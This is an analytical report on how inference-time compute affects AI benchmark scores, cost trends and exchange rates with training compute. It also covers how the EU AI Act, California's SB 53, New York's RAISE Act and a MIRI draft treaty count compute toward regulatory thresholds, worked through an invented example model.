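The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The small gains have different causes. On the two software benchmarks, the usual limits were already generous. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's summary of the same work, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, such as by running code.

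To decide whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen's team looks at the last doubling of the budget:

remaining slope = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

If a score rises from 58% to 60% when the token budget doubles, the curve is still climbing by 6.6 points for each tenfold increase. A gain of less than one point per tenfold increase counts as a plateau. On TerminalBench, all six models were still gaining more than that at 10 million tokens, so their final scores are only lower bounds on what the models can do.

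The token budget also affects a model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. On AISI's short cybersecurity tasks, the best current models have a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend across the past year's models is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

### When two models change places

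If two models' curves have different slopes, their order can depend on the budget. Suppose they score as follows on the same test:

| Tokens per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 40% | 40% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 60% |

Testers will rank A first if they allow 10,000 tokens and B first if they allow a million, and each ranking is correct for the budget tested.

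The comparison also depends on whether compute is measured in tokens or FLOP. If B has ten times as many active parameters as A, each of its tokens takes ten times the compute. At a million tokens each, B scores ten points higher but uses ten times as much compute. With the same compute, A could write 10 million tokens and, if its line stayed straight, would also reach 60%. A would then lead at every smaller FLOP budget.

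METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, sets out several ways to reduce such curves to a single number. One is to fix the score and compare how many tokens each model needs to reach it. This doesn't settle which model is ahead in the example either, because A needs about a third as many tokens as B to reach 30% but about three times as many to reach 50%.

McFadyen's team found that newer models improved mainly by solving problems that older ones never solved, and by succeeding more consistently. They solved problems with fewer tokens on four of six benchmarks, but showed no clear saving on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. Comparing budgets at a fixed score is therefore not enough, because it would require each new model to do everything its predecessor did with the same proportional saving in compute. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores also levelled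 off earliest, so a low token limit can hide much of the difference between generations by stopping the newer model while its score is still rising.

METR describes a similar crossing between AI agents and people. On most tasks today, agents do better than people on small budgets but worse on large ones. METR's "expenditure horizon" is the largest budget at which the agent still matches a person with the same budget. It is undefined if the agent does better at every budget.

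### How much inference replaces how much training

If more training and more inference both raise a score, a developer can trade one for the other. The exchange rate is how many orders of magnitude more inference compute it takes to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute.

The usual estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute are older than reasoning models. In 2021, Andy Jones studied programs that play board games, which can play better by training for longer or by searching more possible moves before each turn. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson examined the trade-off more generally for Epoch AI in 2023. They estimated that increasing inference compute by one to two orders of magnitude can reduce the training compute needed by about one. The rate Ord took from these two studies is 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training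 compute.

Villalobos and Atkinson's curves of equal capability, which relate training compute to inference compute, are L-shaped. More of one kind of compute can make up for less of the other near the corner, but not far along either arm.

Replacing training compute with inference compute saves compute once, during training, but uses more on every answer. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁵ and makes up the difference by using 30 times the inference. If the larger model would have used 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, the smaller one uses 3 × 10¹⁵. The extra inference uses up the saving of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP after about 3 billion answers. A research group with a few thousand hard questions would use far less compute overall with the smaller model, but a popular chatbot would soon use more.

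In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested the exchange rate on recent models. He did the work on a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose proposals for controlling AI rely on limits to training compute. He collected published results on four benchmarks, grouped them into eight ranges by number of tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each range. He then repeated this for groups of models with different amounts of training compute.

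For models from every half-year, scores rose with the number of tokens used to answer, then flattened or fell. Scores generally peaked at higher token counts over time, but the rise did not become consistently steeper or shallower. Models with more training compute scored higher at every token budget. These results suggest that top scores still require a lot of both training compute and tokens.

The flattening is weaker evidence than it looks, because each point averages different models. Some models use many tokens without being especially good, and they can lower the average in the highest token range even if every model would still gain from more tokens. The data also leave out repeated attempts, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Better post-training at richer developers may also explain part of the gap between the curves, as in the leaderboard study by Zhang and colleagues.

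### Checking the 1.4 orders of magnitude

Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate comes from the science questions in GPQA Diamond. To score 70%, models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. He describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts differ by a factor of 14.4, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude.

Both numbers fall within the range of one to two, so the slip doesn't overturn his conclusion. The uncertainty in the training compute matters more. He grouped models into bands half an order of magnitude wide, so models from two bands that start one order apart can differ in compute by 0.5 to 1.5 orders. With 1.2 orders of inference, the exchange rate could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.3, even before allowing for errors in the compute estimates.

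The token counts appear to be totals for the whole benchmark, which has 198 questions. If each run went through the questions once, that is about 560 tokens per question for the heavily trained models, which is typical of an ordinary chat model, and 8,100 for the others, which is typical of a reasoning model. So the comparison may be partly between large models without reasoning training and smaller models with it. In that case, some of what looks like inference compute replacing pretraining is due to reinforcement learning.

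Token counts also need converting to FLOP, because larger models use more compute per token. If developers split a tenfold increase in training compute equally between parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the larger model has about 3.2 times as many parameters and therefore uses about 3.2 times as much compute per token. The smaller model then needs 14.4 times the tokens to match it, but only 4.5 times the FLOP (less than 0.7 orders of magnitude). By that calculation, inference would be a much better substitute for training than it appears from token counts alone.

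The correction from tokens to FLOP can also be small. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took nine times as much compute to train as gpt-oss-20b, but it takes only 1.4 times as much per token because it has 5.1 billion active parameters to the smaller model's 3.6 billion. Comparing an exchange rate in tokens with one in FLOP requires the models' active parameter counts.

For the same pair of models, the rate also depends on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one between the low and high reasoning settings, for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools in conversation with a user, the smaller model gained more. Each slope comes from only two points, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but no single exchange rate fits both tests.

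Larger models don't necessarily give shorter answers. In *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026) tested five models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. The tasks were simple and adjustable in size, such as adding a list of numbers. Larger models could handle longer lists, but their correct answers used about as many tokens as those of the smaller models. A correct answer from the largest model therefore took nearly 50 times the compute of one from the smallest. The answers may have been similar in length because all five models learned to reason from R1, so the result may not hold for models that learned through their own reinforcement learning.

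### Separating better reasoning from longer reasoning

A compute-equivalent gain measures a new technique's benefit by how much training compute would have to increase to produce the same benefit. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Anson Ho and Arden Berg use this measure to ask how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

Researchers fitted an S-curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's non-reasoning models. They read off the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided it by GPT-4o's pretraining compute. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9. Across three benchmarks and several pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20% more training compute than the models they were compared with.

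Ho and Berg used two Anthropic models to divide the gain between training and inference. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without "extended thinking", a long chain of reasoning before the answer. They attributed the improvement from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking to training, and the further improvement with extended thinking to inference. The two improvements were roughly equal. Since compute-equivalent gains multiply, an equal split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2 times for each.

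They acknowledge that the fitted curve ignores other improvements in pretraining, that there are few models to fit, and that the assumption about Claude 3.7 Sonnet may be wrong. About 10% of the benchmarks they examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, including GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. The gains were largest in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers.

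A further problem is that 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, so part of the gain credited to training came from inference. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, corrects for this with the same data. He plots 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of the tokens it used and draws a line through them. The line gives the score that 3.7 Sonnet would have had with as few tokens as 3.5 Sonnet. The gap between that score and 3.5 Sonnet's actual score is the gain at equal length, and he attributes the rest to longer answers:

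| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer chains (points) | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains had about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, so the extra 28 points required about 30 times as much compute on every question. The split is less certain on the Mock AIME, because 3.5 Sonnet scored so close to zero that a straight line may not be the right fit. Ord says the gain at equal length is still much the smaller part with an S-curve.

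Ord's measurements support the claim that most of the gain appears only when the model writes more, but they don't show that reinforcement learning contributed little. Ord notes that this training taught the model to use long chains of reasoning productively, and his analysis has no data on what 3.5 Sonnet could do with 30 times as many tokens. GPT-4o gained little on the AIME from a vote over 64 answers, which suggests that extra tokens may do little for a model without the training. If so, one could lengthen the answers first, find almost no improvement, and then credit nearly all of the gain to the training.

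The two ways of assigning credit disagree because the gain requires both reinforcement learning and inference compute. A compute-based measure therefore can't assign a fixed share of the gain to either one. The useful result is a pair of curves showing the older and newer models' scores at several inference budgets. Here, outsiders have the older model's score at only one budget, and they have data for only one pair of models.

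### Whether the inference cost lasts

Ord concludes from his figures that if most progress comes from longer answers, each advance makes the model more expensive to use. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays for longer answers every time the model answers.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model may use more tokens simply because it is doing larger tasks. Suppose an hour's work costs $100 from a person and $5 from a model. If the next model does a job for $50 that would cost $1,000 from a person, the model's cost has risen tenfold but is still 5% of the human cost, and this kind of growth can continue. If the next model instead costs $50 for the same one-hour job, it costs half as much as the person, and another tenfold increase would make it five times as expensive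 as the person.

Redwood, an AI safety organisation, suspects that most progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, with exceptions such as the mathematics olympiad results. The post argues for the distinction with charts of made-up data, which illustrate what to measure but aren't evidence of what happened. A commenter suggested an easy test, which is to check whether the cost per task has been doubling faster than the length of task that models can complete.

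AISI compared the fewest tokens that any tested model needed for a task with the time a skilled person takes, using 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens grew as a power of human time, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0. An exponent of 1 means that token use per hour of human work stays constant, as in Redwood's account.

However, AISI also says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one millions, and a week's work billions. Those figures don't fit the exponent. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so with an exponent of 1 it should take 2,400 times as many tokens as one minute. Going from thousands to billions is a factor of at least 100,000, which implies an exponent of about 1.5. Token use per hour of human work would then rise steeply with the length of the job, which would support Ord's view. AISI describes this analysis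 as forthcoming, and settling the question may require the full data.

In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI objects instead that the cost of any particular ability falls quickly once a model has it. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold, or a little over fivefold at an annual rate. Epoch estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At that rate, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years.

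Smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, shorter reasoning, better software and better chips all contribute to the trend. Epoch warns that benchmarks may exaggerate it, because models trained to imitate others tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use.

Ruiloba Portilla finds a faster decline in cost on a broader set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. He tracked the cheapest model to reach each of several scores on the index and found that the cost of running the tests fell by a median factor of 73 per year. The weighted average is a factor of 32,000, almost entirely because one score level starts from the very expensive o1. Leaving that level out gives a factor of 27. The cost is clearly falling, but these estimates differ so much that a budget would need a wide range of rates.

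Ord's concern can still hold. METR cites a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that found a fixed level of ability is becoming much cheaper, while the best performance available keeps requiring more spending. Evaluators usually test the newest models on the hardest tasks those models can do, so they need a growing budget.

### Improvement beyond the lengths used in training

Developers cap the length of the rollouts that a reasoning model learns from, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, Tillman (2026) asks whether a model keeps improving when it gets more compute per task than it had in training. He calls this compute extrapolation.

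Tillman defines a limit, N, such that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. Any improvement with compute above N counts as extrapolation. Using the single largest training task as the limit would be misleading. If one task had used 10,000 times as much compute as every other, the model would have learned almost nothing from it, but using that much compute later would no longer count as extrapolation.

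He describes it with two numbers. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which scores stop rising. The slope compares the improvement above N with what the curve below N would predict:

score at compute C = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here f is a curve fitted to scores at compute levels below N, and p is the slope. Suppose a model gains 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute up to N, where it scores 50%. The curve then predicts 60% at 10N. If the model scores 55% there, p is 0.5. If its score stops rising at 20N, its ceiling is 20.

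Tillman believes that o1 and R1 had little or no ability to extrapolate, meaning to make good use of more inference compute per task than they used in training. He thinks developers began to master this only within the past year, perhaps only in some domains, and expects it to come more easily in mathematics and cybersecurity, where a model can check its progress. If he is right, training compute per task no longer limits how much inference compute a model can use well. Dangerous abilities also become harder to test, because a tester can't assume that performance stops improving beyond the amount of compute used per task in training.

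The public evidence fits this but doesn't establish it. AISI and Irregular, a security company, found that since November 2025 new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than cybersecurity tests usually allow. In another test, where models must rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model was still making progress after using up to a billion tokens. But these comparisons are with the limits testers had set, and only the developers know N.

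Token totals may also exaggerate how far a test goes beyond a model's training. AISI's budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent that rereads 100,000 tokens of earlier work and writes 500 new ones at each step will use about 50 million tokens in 500 steps, but write only 250,000. Cursor has reported training rollouts that run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a 50-million-token test might not go beyond a modern model's training. Total tokens are also a poor guide to FLOP for agents, because rereading takes much less compute than the total suggests when the software stores the results of earlier processing.

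Tillman expects the ceiling to rise as developers improve how models manage long contexts and divide work among many agents. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence*, Naam is sceptical about the agents. In the experiments he reviews, adding agents mostly increased the number of problems solved in the same time, while the gains on harder problems shrank quickly and may have stopped. He acknowledges that there is little data so far.

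A developer could measure compute extrapolation directly, because it knows how it distributed its training compute. In practice, everyone else can test for it by raising the inference budget until the score stops improving.

### What a reported score should state

In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown recommends reporting curves of performance against compute instead of single numbers. McFadyen's team reaches the same conclusion. Testers still need to describe how they produced a curve, because several of their choices can shift it as much as a new model would.

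A report should state what its budget counts, because limits on output tokens, total tokens, time and number of steps stop different runs. If it compares models of different sizes, it should also give the cost or, where the developer has published the number of active parameters, an estimate of the FLOP. The total should include expenses outside the model too, such as METR's example of the experiments an agent runs while it improves a piece of software.

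The number of attempts matters as much as their length. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit repeatedly added 9 points when it wasn't told whether its answers were right, and 25 points when it was. Telling the model suits a task like breaking into a computer, where the attacker can see whether an attempt worked, but not a medical question, where the user can't. Reported scores should also state which submission counts. In McFadyen's main results, a question counts as correct if any submission was correct. A user without an answer key would not know which submission to choose, and counting only the first or the last lowered scores on most benchmarks.

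A full description of the compute a model used to answer also includes its tools and instructions. A model with a Python interpreter can check its calculations, and a program that summarizes earlier work lets a run continue past the point where it would otherwise have stopped. METR adds that a model should be told its budget in advance, because a person with a week would plan differently from a person with a day. The score at 10,000 tokens in a million-token run may therefore differ from the score in a separate run limited to 10,000 tokens.

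Most of the conditions behind a headline score can be stated with it in a sentence or two, for example: "The model solved 60% of 100 problems, averaged over five runs each, with a Python tool, one submission, no feedback and up to 10 million tokens per run, including input. The score was still rising by 7 points per tenfold increase in tokens when the runs ended."

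## Choosing which compute to count

Testers can publish a curve of scores against inference compute, but a trend line or a legal threshold usually needs one number per model. Several numbers are reasonable candidates, and they can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same model.

### One invented model, eight totals

Suppose a company releases a reasoning model called Heron. The inputs are invented:

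- Heron has 100 billion active parameters, and the company pretrained it on 12 trillion tokens.
- One trillion of those tokens are synthetic, meaning that a model wrote them. The author was Egret, an older and larger model from the same company with 250 billion active parameters. Egret wrote 4 trillion tokens and the company kept a quarter.
- Egret's own training took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
- During reinforcement learning, Heron generated 2.5 trillion tokens, and the company trained on each of them once. Fine-tuning was small enough to ignore.
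- The rest of the year's R&D, including Egret's writing, cost nine times as much as Heron's final training run. It ran at half the utilisation, so each dollar bought half as many FLOP. Heron was the company's only release that year.
- Algorithms had become three times more efficient in each of the previous two years.
- Heron writes 50,000 tokens on a hard question, where a chat model of the same size would write 500.

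| Measure | Calculation | Total (FLOP) | Who can find it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training alone | 8 × 10¹¹ × (2.5 × 10¹²) | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | the developer |
| Pretraining alone | 6 × 10¹¹ × (12 × 10¹²) | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | anyone, if the developer publishes parameters and tokens |
| Final training run | sum of the two | 9.2 × 10²⁴ | the developer; outsiders roughly, from chips and training time |
| Cumulative count | final run + 2 × (2.5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹²) | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | the developer, if it generated the data itself |
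| Cumulative count with Egret's training | the above + 3 × 10²⁵ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | someone who knows every parent model |
| R&D compute | final run × (1 + 9 × ½) | 5.1 × 10²⁵ | the developer; sometimes investors, in money |
| Effective compute | final run × 3² | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | nobody directly, because it needs an estimate of algorithmic progress |
| Training and inference combined | final run × 100^(2/3) | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | someone who knows the final run and chooses an inference budget |

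The first three totals are below 10²⁵ FLOP, the European Union's threshold for extra obligations, and the other five are above it. Heron's legal position therefore depends on which definition is used, even if every measurement is correct.

Pretraining compute is the easiest for outsiders to estimate, but it is the same for Heron and a chat model built on the same base. Post-training compute ignores the base model, so a small model with a long reinforcement learning run could rank above Heron. It works best for comparing versions built on the same base model, such as Cursor's Composer 1 and 1.5.

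Adding pretraining and reinforcement learning compute gives the total for the final training run, but the total doesn't show how much went to each. A model with the same total as Heron but hardly any reinforcement learning would be very different. Reporting both figures is therefore more informative than reporting only their sum, which readers can calculate themselves.

Even developers may not have exact figures, because they don't necessarily track the compute behind each model (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*). A company near a threshold could also claim that it spread its compute over several models or used much of it inefficiently.

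### R&D compute

R&D compute covers experiments, failed runs and data generation as well as the final run. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on R&D compute at three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
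| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, come from their stock-market listing documents. The compute for the final runs is estimated, and Denain and Wu priced it at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Because companies pay for compute months before a release, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later.

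MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, which is too low because the R&D total still includes the experiments for those models. Z.ai's share is probably too high, because its R&D total covers only computing services from other companies, not its own hardware.

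All three shares measure money. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs have a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Heron's final run took 10% of the company's spending but 18% of its FLOP.

The main conclusion holds despite these problems. Counting only final training runs leaves out most of what these companies spent on developing models. It can also miss a change in strategy, such as OpenAI's use of a smaller final run for GPT-5 while its total R&D compute was growing.

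R&D compute is a poor way to rank models. It is a total for a company over a period, so a company with several releases has to divide it between them somehow. It also penalizes companies that do more of the exploring. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the leaders can learn from them which ideas work, skip many experiments and put more of its budget into final runs. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this explanation, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

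### Effective compute and the weighted sum

Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms by estimating how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with an earlier year's methods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that raw training compute grows about 4.5 times a year and that algorithms improve about 3 times a year, so effective compute grows more than tenfold a year. Anthropic informally estimates another threefold gain from post-training techniques, which would bring the growth to more than thirtyfold.

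The result is only as reliable as the estimate of algorithmic progress. Ellis-Mohr's team cites a range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year. Over two years that is a factor of 4 to 36, which puts Heron's effective compute between 3.7 × 10²⁵ and 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much less compute newer models need for the same performance. Using effective compute to test whether compute predicts capability would therefore be circular, because effective compute already depends on measured capability.

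Effective compute also applies an industry average to every developer, even though we often want to know how developers differ. Many post-training techniques work by using more inference compute, so applying the extra factor for post-training and then adding a term for inference counts part of the gain twice.

Ellis-Mohr and colleagues propose including inference directly:

combined compute = a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute)

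They call this measure imperfect and leave the weights a and b open. One way to set them is from the exchange rate between training and inference compute. If 1.5 orders of magnitude of inference compute replace one of training compute, b is two-thirds of a. Heron uses 100 times as much inference compute per question as the chat model, which at this rate is equivalent to 22 times as much training compute. It would be equivalent to 100 times as much at an exchange rate of 1, and 10 times as much at a rate of 2. Heron's total could therefore be from 9 × 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

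The formula also assumes that inference can replace training without limit. With the same weights, it implies that a model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP could match one trained with 10²⁵ by using about 30 million times as much inference. The evidence on plateaus is against this, and a 10²⁰ model may lack the knowledge for most hard tasks. The weighted sum is reasonable for comparing models within an order of magnitude or two of each other, at budgets where more inference still improves both. It is awkward as a legal measure because a model has a different total for every inference budget a user might choose.

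### Models that learn from other models

Heron's total depends on how much of Egret's compute is counted. Egret wrote training text for Heron, and counting only that writing adds 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to Heron's final run. But Egret could write good training text because of the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train it, and counting that as well nearly quadruples the cumulative total.

Researchers call training on another model's outputs distillation, and it happens between companies too. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. Suppose an exchange averages 5,000 tokens and Claude has 200 billion active parameters (both are guesses). Writing those 65 billion tokens took

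2 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (6.5 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.6 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than a thousandth of the 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for training Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A count that includes the writing but not the parent's training would capture little of what MiniMax gained. MiniMax couldn't calculate even the writing compute without knowing Claude's size.

Counting the parent's training in full also has problems. If a hundred companies trained on Egret's outputs, each would add the same 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a small model fine-tuned in an afternoon would have a higher total than Heron's final run. Egret may have had parents too, and recent web text includes text written by many models. Denain and Wu mention that GLM-5, a Z.ai model, often identifies itself as Claude, which could come from deliberate distillation or just from text online.

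No single total handles distillation well. It is better to count the developer's own compute and name the parent models next to it. In *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster on AI regulation, Caparelli Piochi also treats distillation as a matter for disclosing a model's origins, separate from any rule about inference.

### The EU's counting rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain which compute counts toward this threshold. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively,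 but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines' main examples are:

| Counts | Need not count |
|---|---|
| all training that updates the model's parameters | training a parent model for distillation |
| generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
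| training any earlier model whose weights the developer builds on | training reward models and other auxiliary models |
| | experiments that help only through what staff learn from them |
| | evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) |

The annex with these rules doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but reinforcement learning updates the parameters, so its training passes clearly count. Rollouts probably count too, even discarded ones, because they are private, model-generated text for training. In the guidelines' example, a developer generates 100 samples, trains on the best 10 and has to count all 100. Developers can leave out the compute used to train a reward model. The annex doesn't say whether running that model to score rollouts counts, though the general rule suggests that it does.

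By these rules, Heron's total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. On a literal reading, if the developer published Egret's trillion tokens, it could leave out the compute used to generate them. If it also published the discarded tokens, the total would fall to 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, even though Heron itself would be the same. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That makes sense for text a developer finds online, but much less for text it generated itself.

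Developers need only estimate compute to within 30%, in their best judgement. A developer could honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ for Heron and stay within that margin. Under the guidelines, developers can either count operations or estimate them from chip time. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision.

A second threshold, 10²³ FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". It is debatable whether generating a rollout does so. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter model, trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world, for which inference took about four times as much compute as training. A narrow reading could leave out most of that run. (The usual formula gives generation only a third as much compute as training,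 so the run may have discarded many rollouts, or the figure may measure chip time.)

Developers have to estimate the total before they start the main pretraining run, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Further training by the same company counts toward the same model, even after release. A model released below 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore cross the threshold months later if the company adds reinforcement learning.

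Different rules apply to a company that modifies another company's model. It normally becomes responsible as a provider in its own right if the modification takes more than a third of the original model's training compute. Heron's reinforcement learning took 28% of its pretraining compute, so a second company that did only that stage would stay below the threshold. Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 took more than five times the base model's pretraining compute, which would be far above it.

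A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that it isn't among the most advanced, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. Benchmark scores are relevant in both cases.

### California, New York and the draft treaty

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The law defines this total to include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an existing model. A company that builds on someone else's base model therefore has to count the base model's training. The definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

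New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, also set a threshold of 10^26 operations but added a minimum compute cost of $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from a covered model if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million, so nobody had to add up the compute of parent and child models. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's, and the distillation clause may no longer be in force.

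MIRI's governance team has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. As Ruiloba Portilla describes it, the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require declaration, approval and oversight above 10²². It would also prohibit post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP. This separate limit matters most for models that already exist, because a limit on pretraining alone wouldn't stop someone from improving a strong base model without another large pretraining run.

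| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Heron's total | Reinforcement learning | Inference after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵, above | counts, probably including rollouts | doesn't count |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 9.2 × 10²⁴, below | counts, by name | doesn't count |
| New York's RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | 10²⁶, plus a minimum cost | 9.2 × 10²⁴, below | counts as part of training | doesn't count |
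| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ for a training run, 10²³ for post-training | 9.2 × 10²⁴ and 2.0 × 10²⁴, above both | has its own limit | doesn't count |

MIRI's post-training limit may be looser than it looks. DeepSeek used around 10²² FLOP of reinforcement learning to turn its base model into R1-Zero, a tenth of the limit. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would have broken the main limit more than three times over, but anyone who already had that base model could have added the reasoning ability legally. (They would still have needed approval if the run took more than 10²² FLOP.)

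The limit also needs a firm definition of post-training. Composer 2.5, for example, went through continued pretraining on code before its reinforcement learning. A developer near the limit would have a reason to label as much compute as possible pretraining.

### Whether inference defeats a training threshold

None of these rules counts the compute that a model uses after release. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that this omission could undermine them. He suggests that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times more inference compute. Matching a tenfold increase in training compute usually takes 10 to 100 times more inference compute, so the same jump would take between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times more.

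A boosted answer wouldn't necessarily cost much. If an ordinary answer takes 10¹⁴ FLOP, the boosted one takes 10¹⁸. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 10% utilisation, would need just under three hours to produce it, which would cost about $6 at $2 an hour. A million such answers would take as much compute as training the model, so no company could offer them to everyone. But a person who wanted help with a weapon might need only a few. Ord expects the threat to appear first through very large amounts of inference on a small number of important tasks.

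The main objection is that models may stop improving long before they get that far, as the plateaus in Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest. He concludes that this slightly weakens Ord's example, but still thinks anyone setting a threshold should account for the gains from inference. However, his data leave out repeated attempts, which someone with a few valuable problems and a way to check answers would use. The plateaus are evidence against a jump of three orders of magnitude, but they don't rule out a jump of one.

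Ord doesn't want to abandon thresholds. Models trained with a lot of compute can also use extra inference, so the most capable models will probably still be among them. A threshold also lets regulators concentrate on a few developers and leave the rest alone.

This defence works better for rules with a relative standard than for those with an absolute one. The EU defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". If inference improves every model by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same and the threshold still identifies the most capable models. MIRI's draft uses an absolute standard because it is meant to prevent any model from becoming dangerous, and the same improvement may make some models below its limit dangerous.

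The relative standard has already missed at least one model. Caparelli Piochi points out that DeepSeek-R1 matched o1's reported performance with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training, roughly a third of the EU's threshold. DeepSeek's efficient training explains this at least as well as inference does. Both models write long chains of reasoning, so R1 didn't catch up by substituting inference for the training compute that o1 had used. The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is an unreliable line between leading models and the rest, and would be even if nobody scaled inference.

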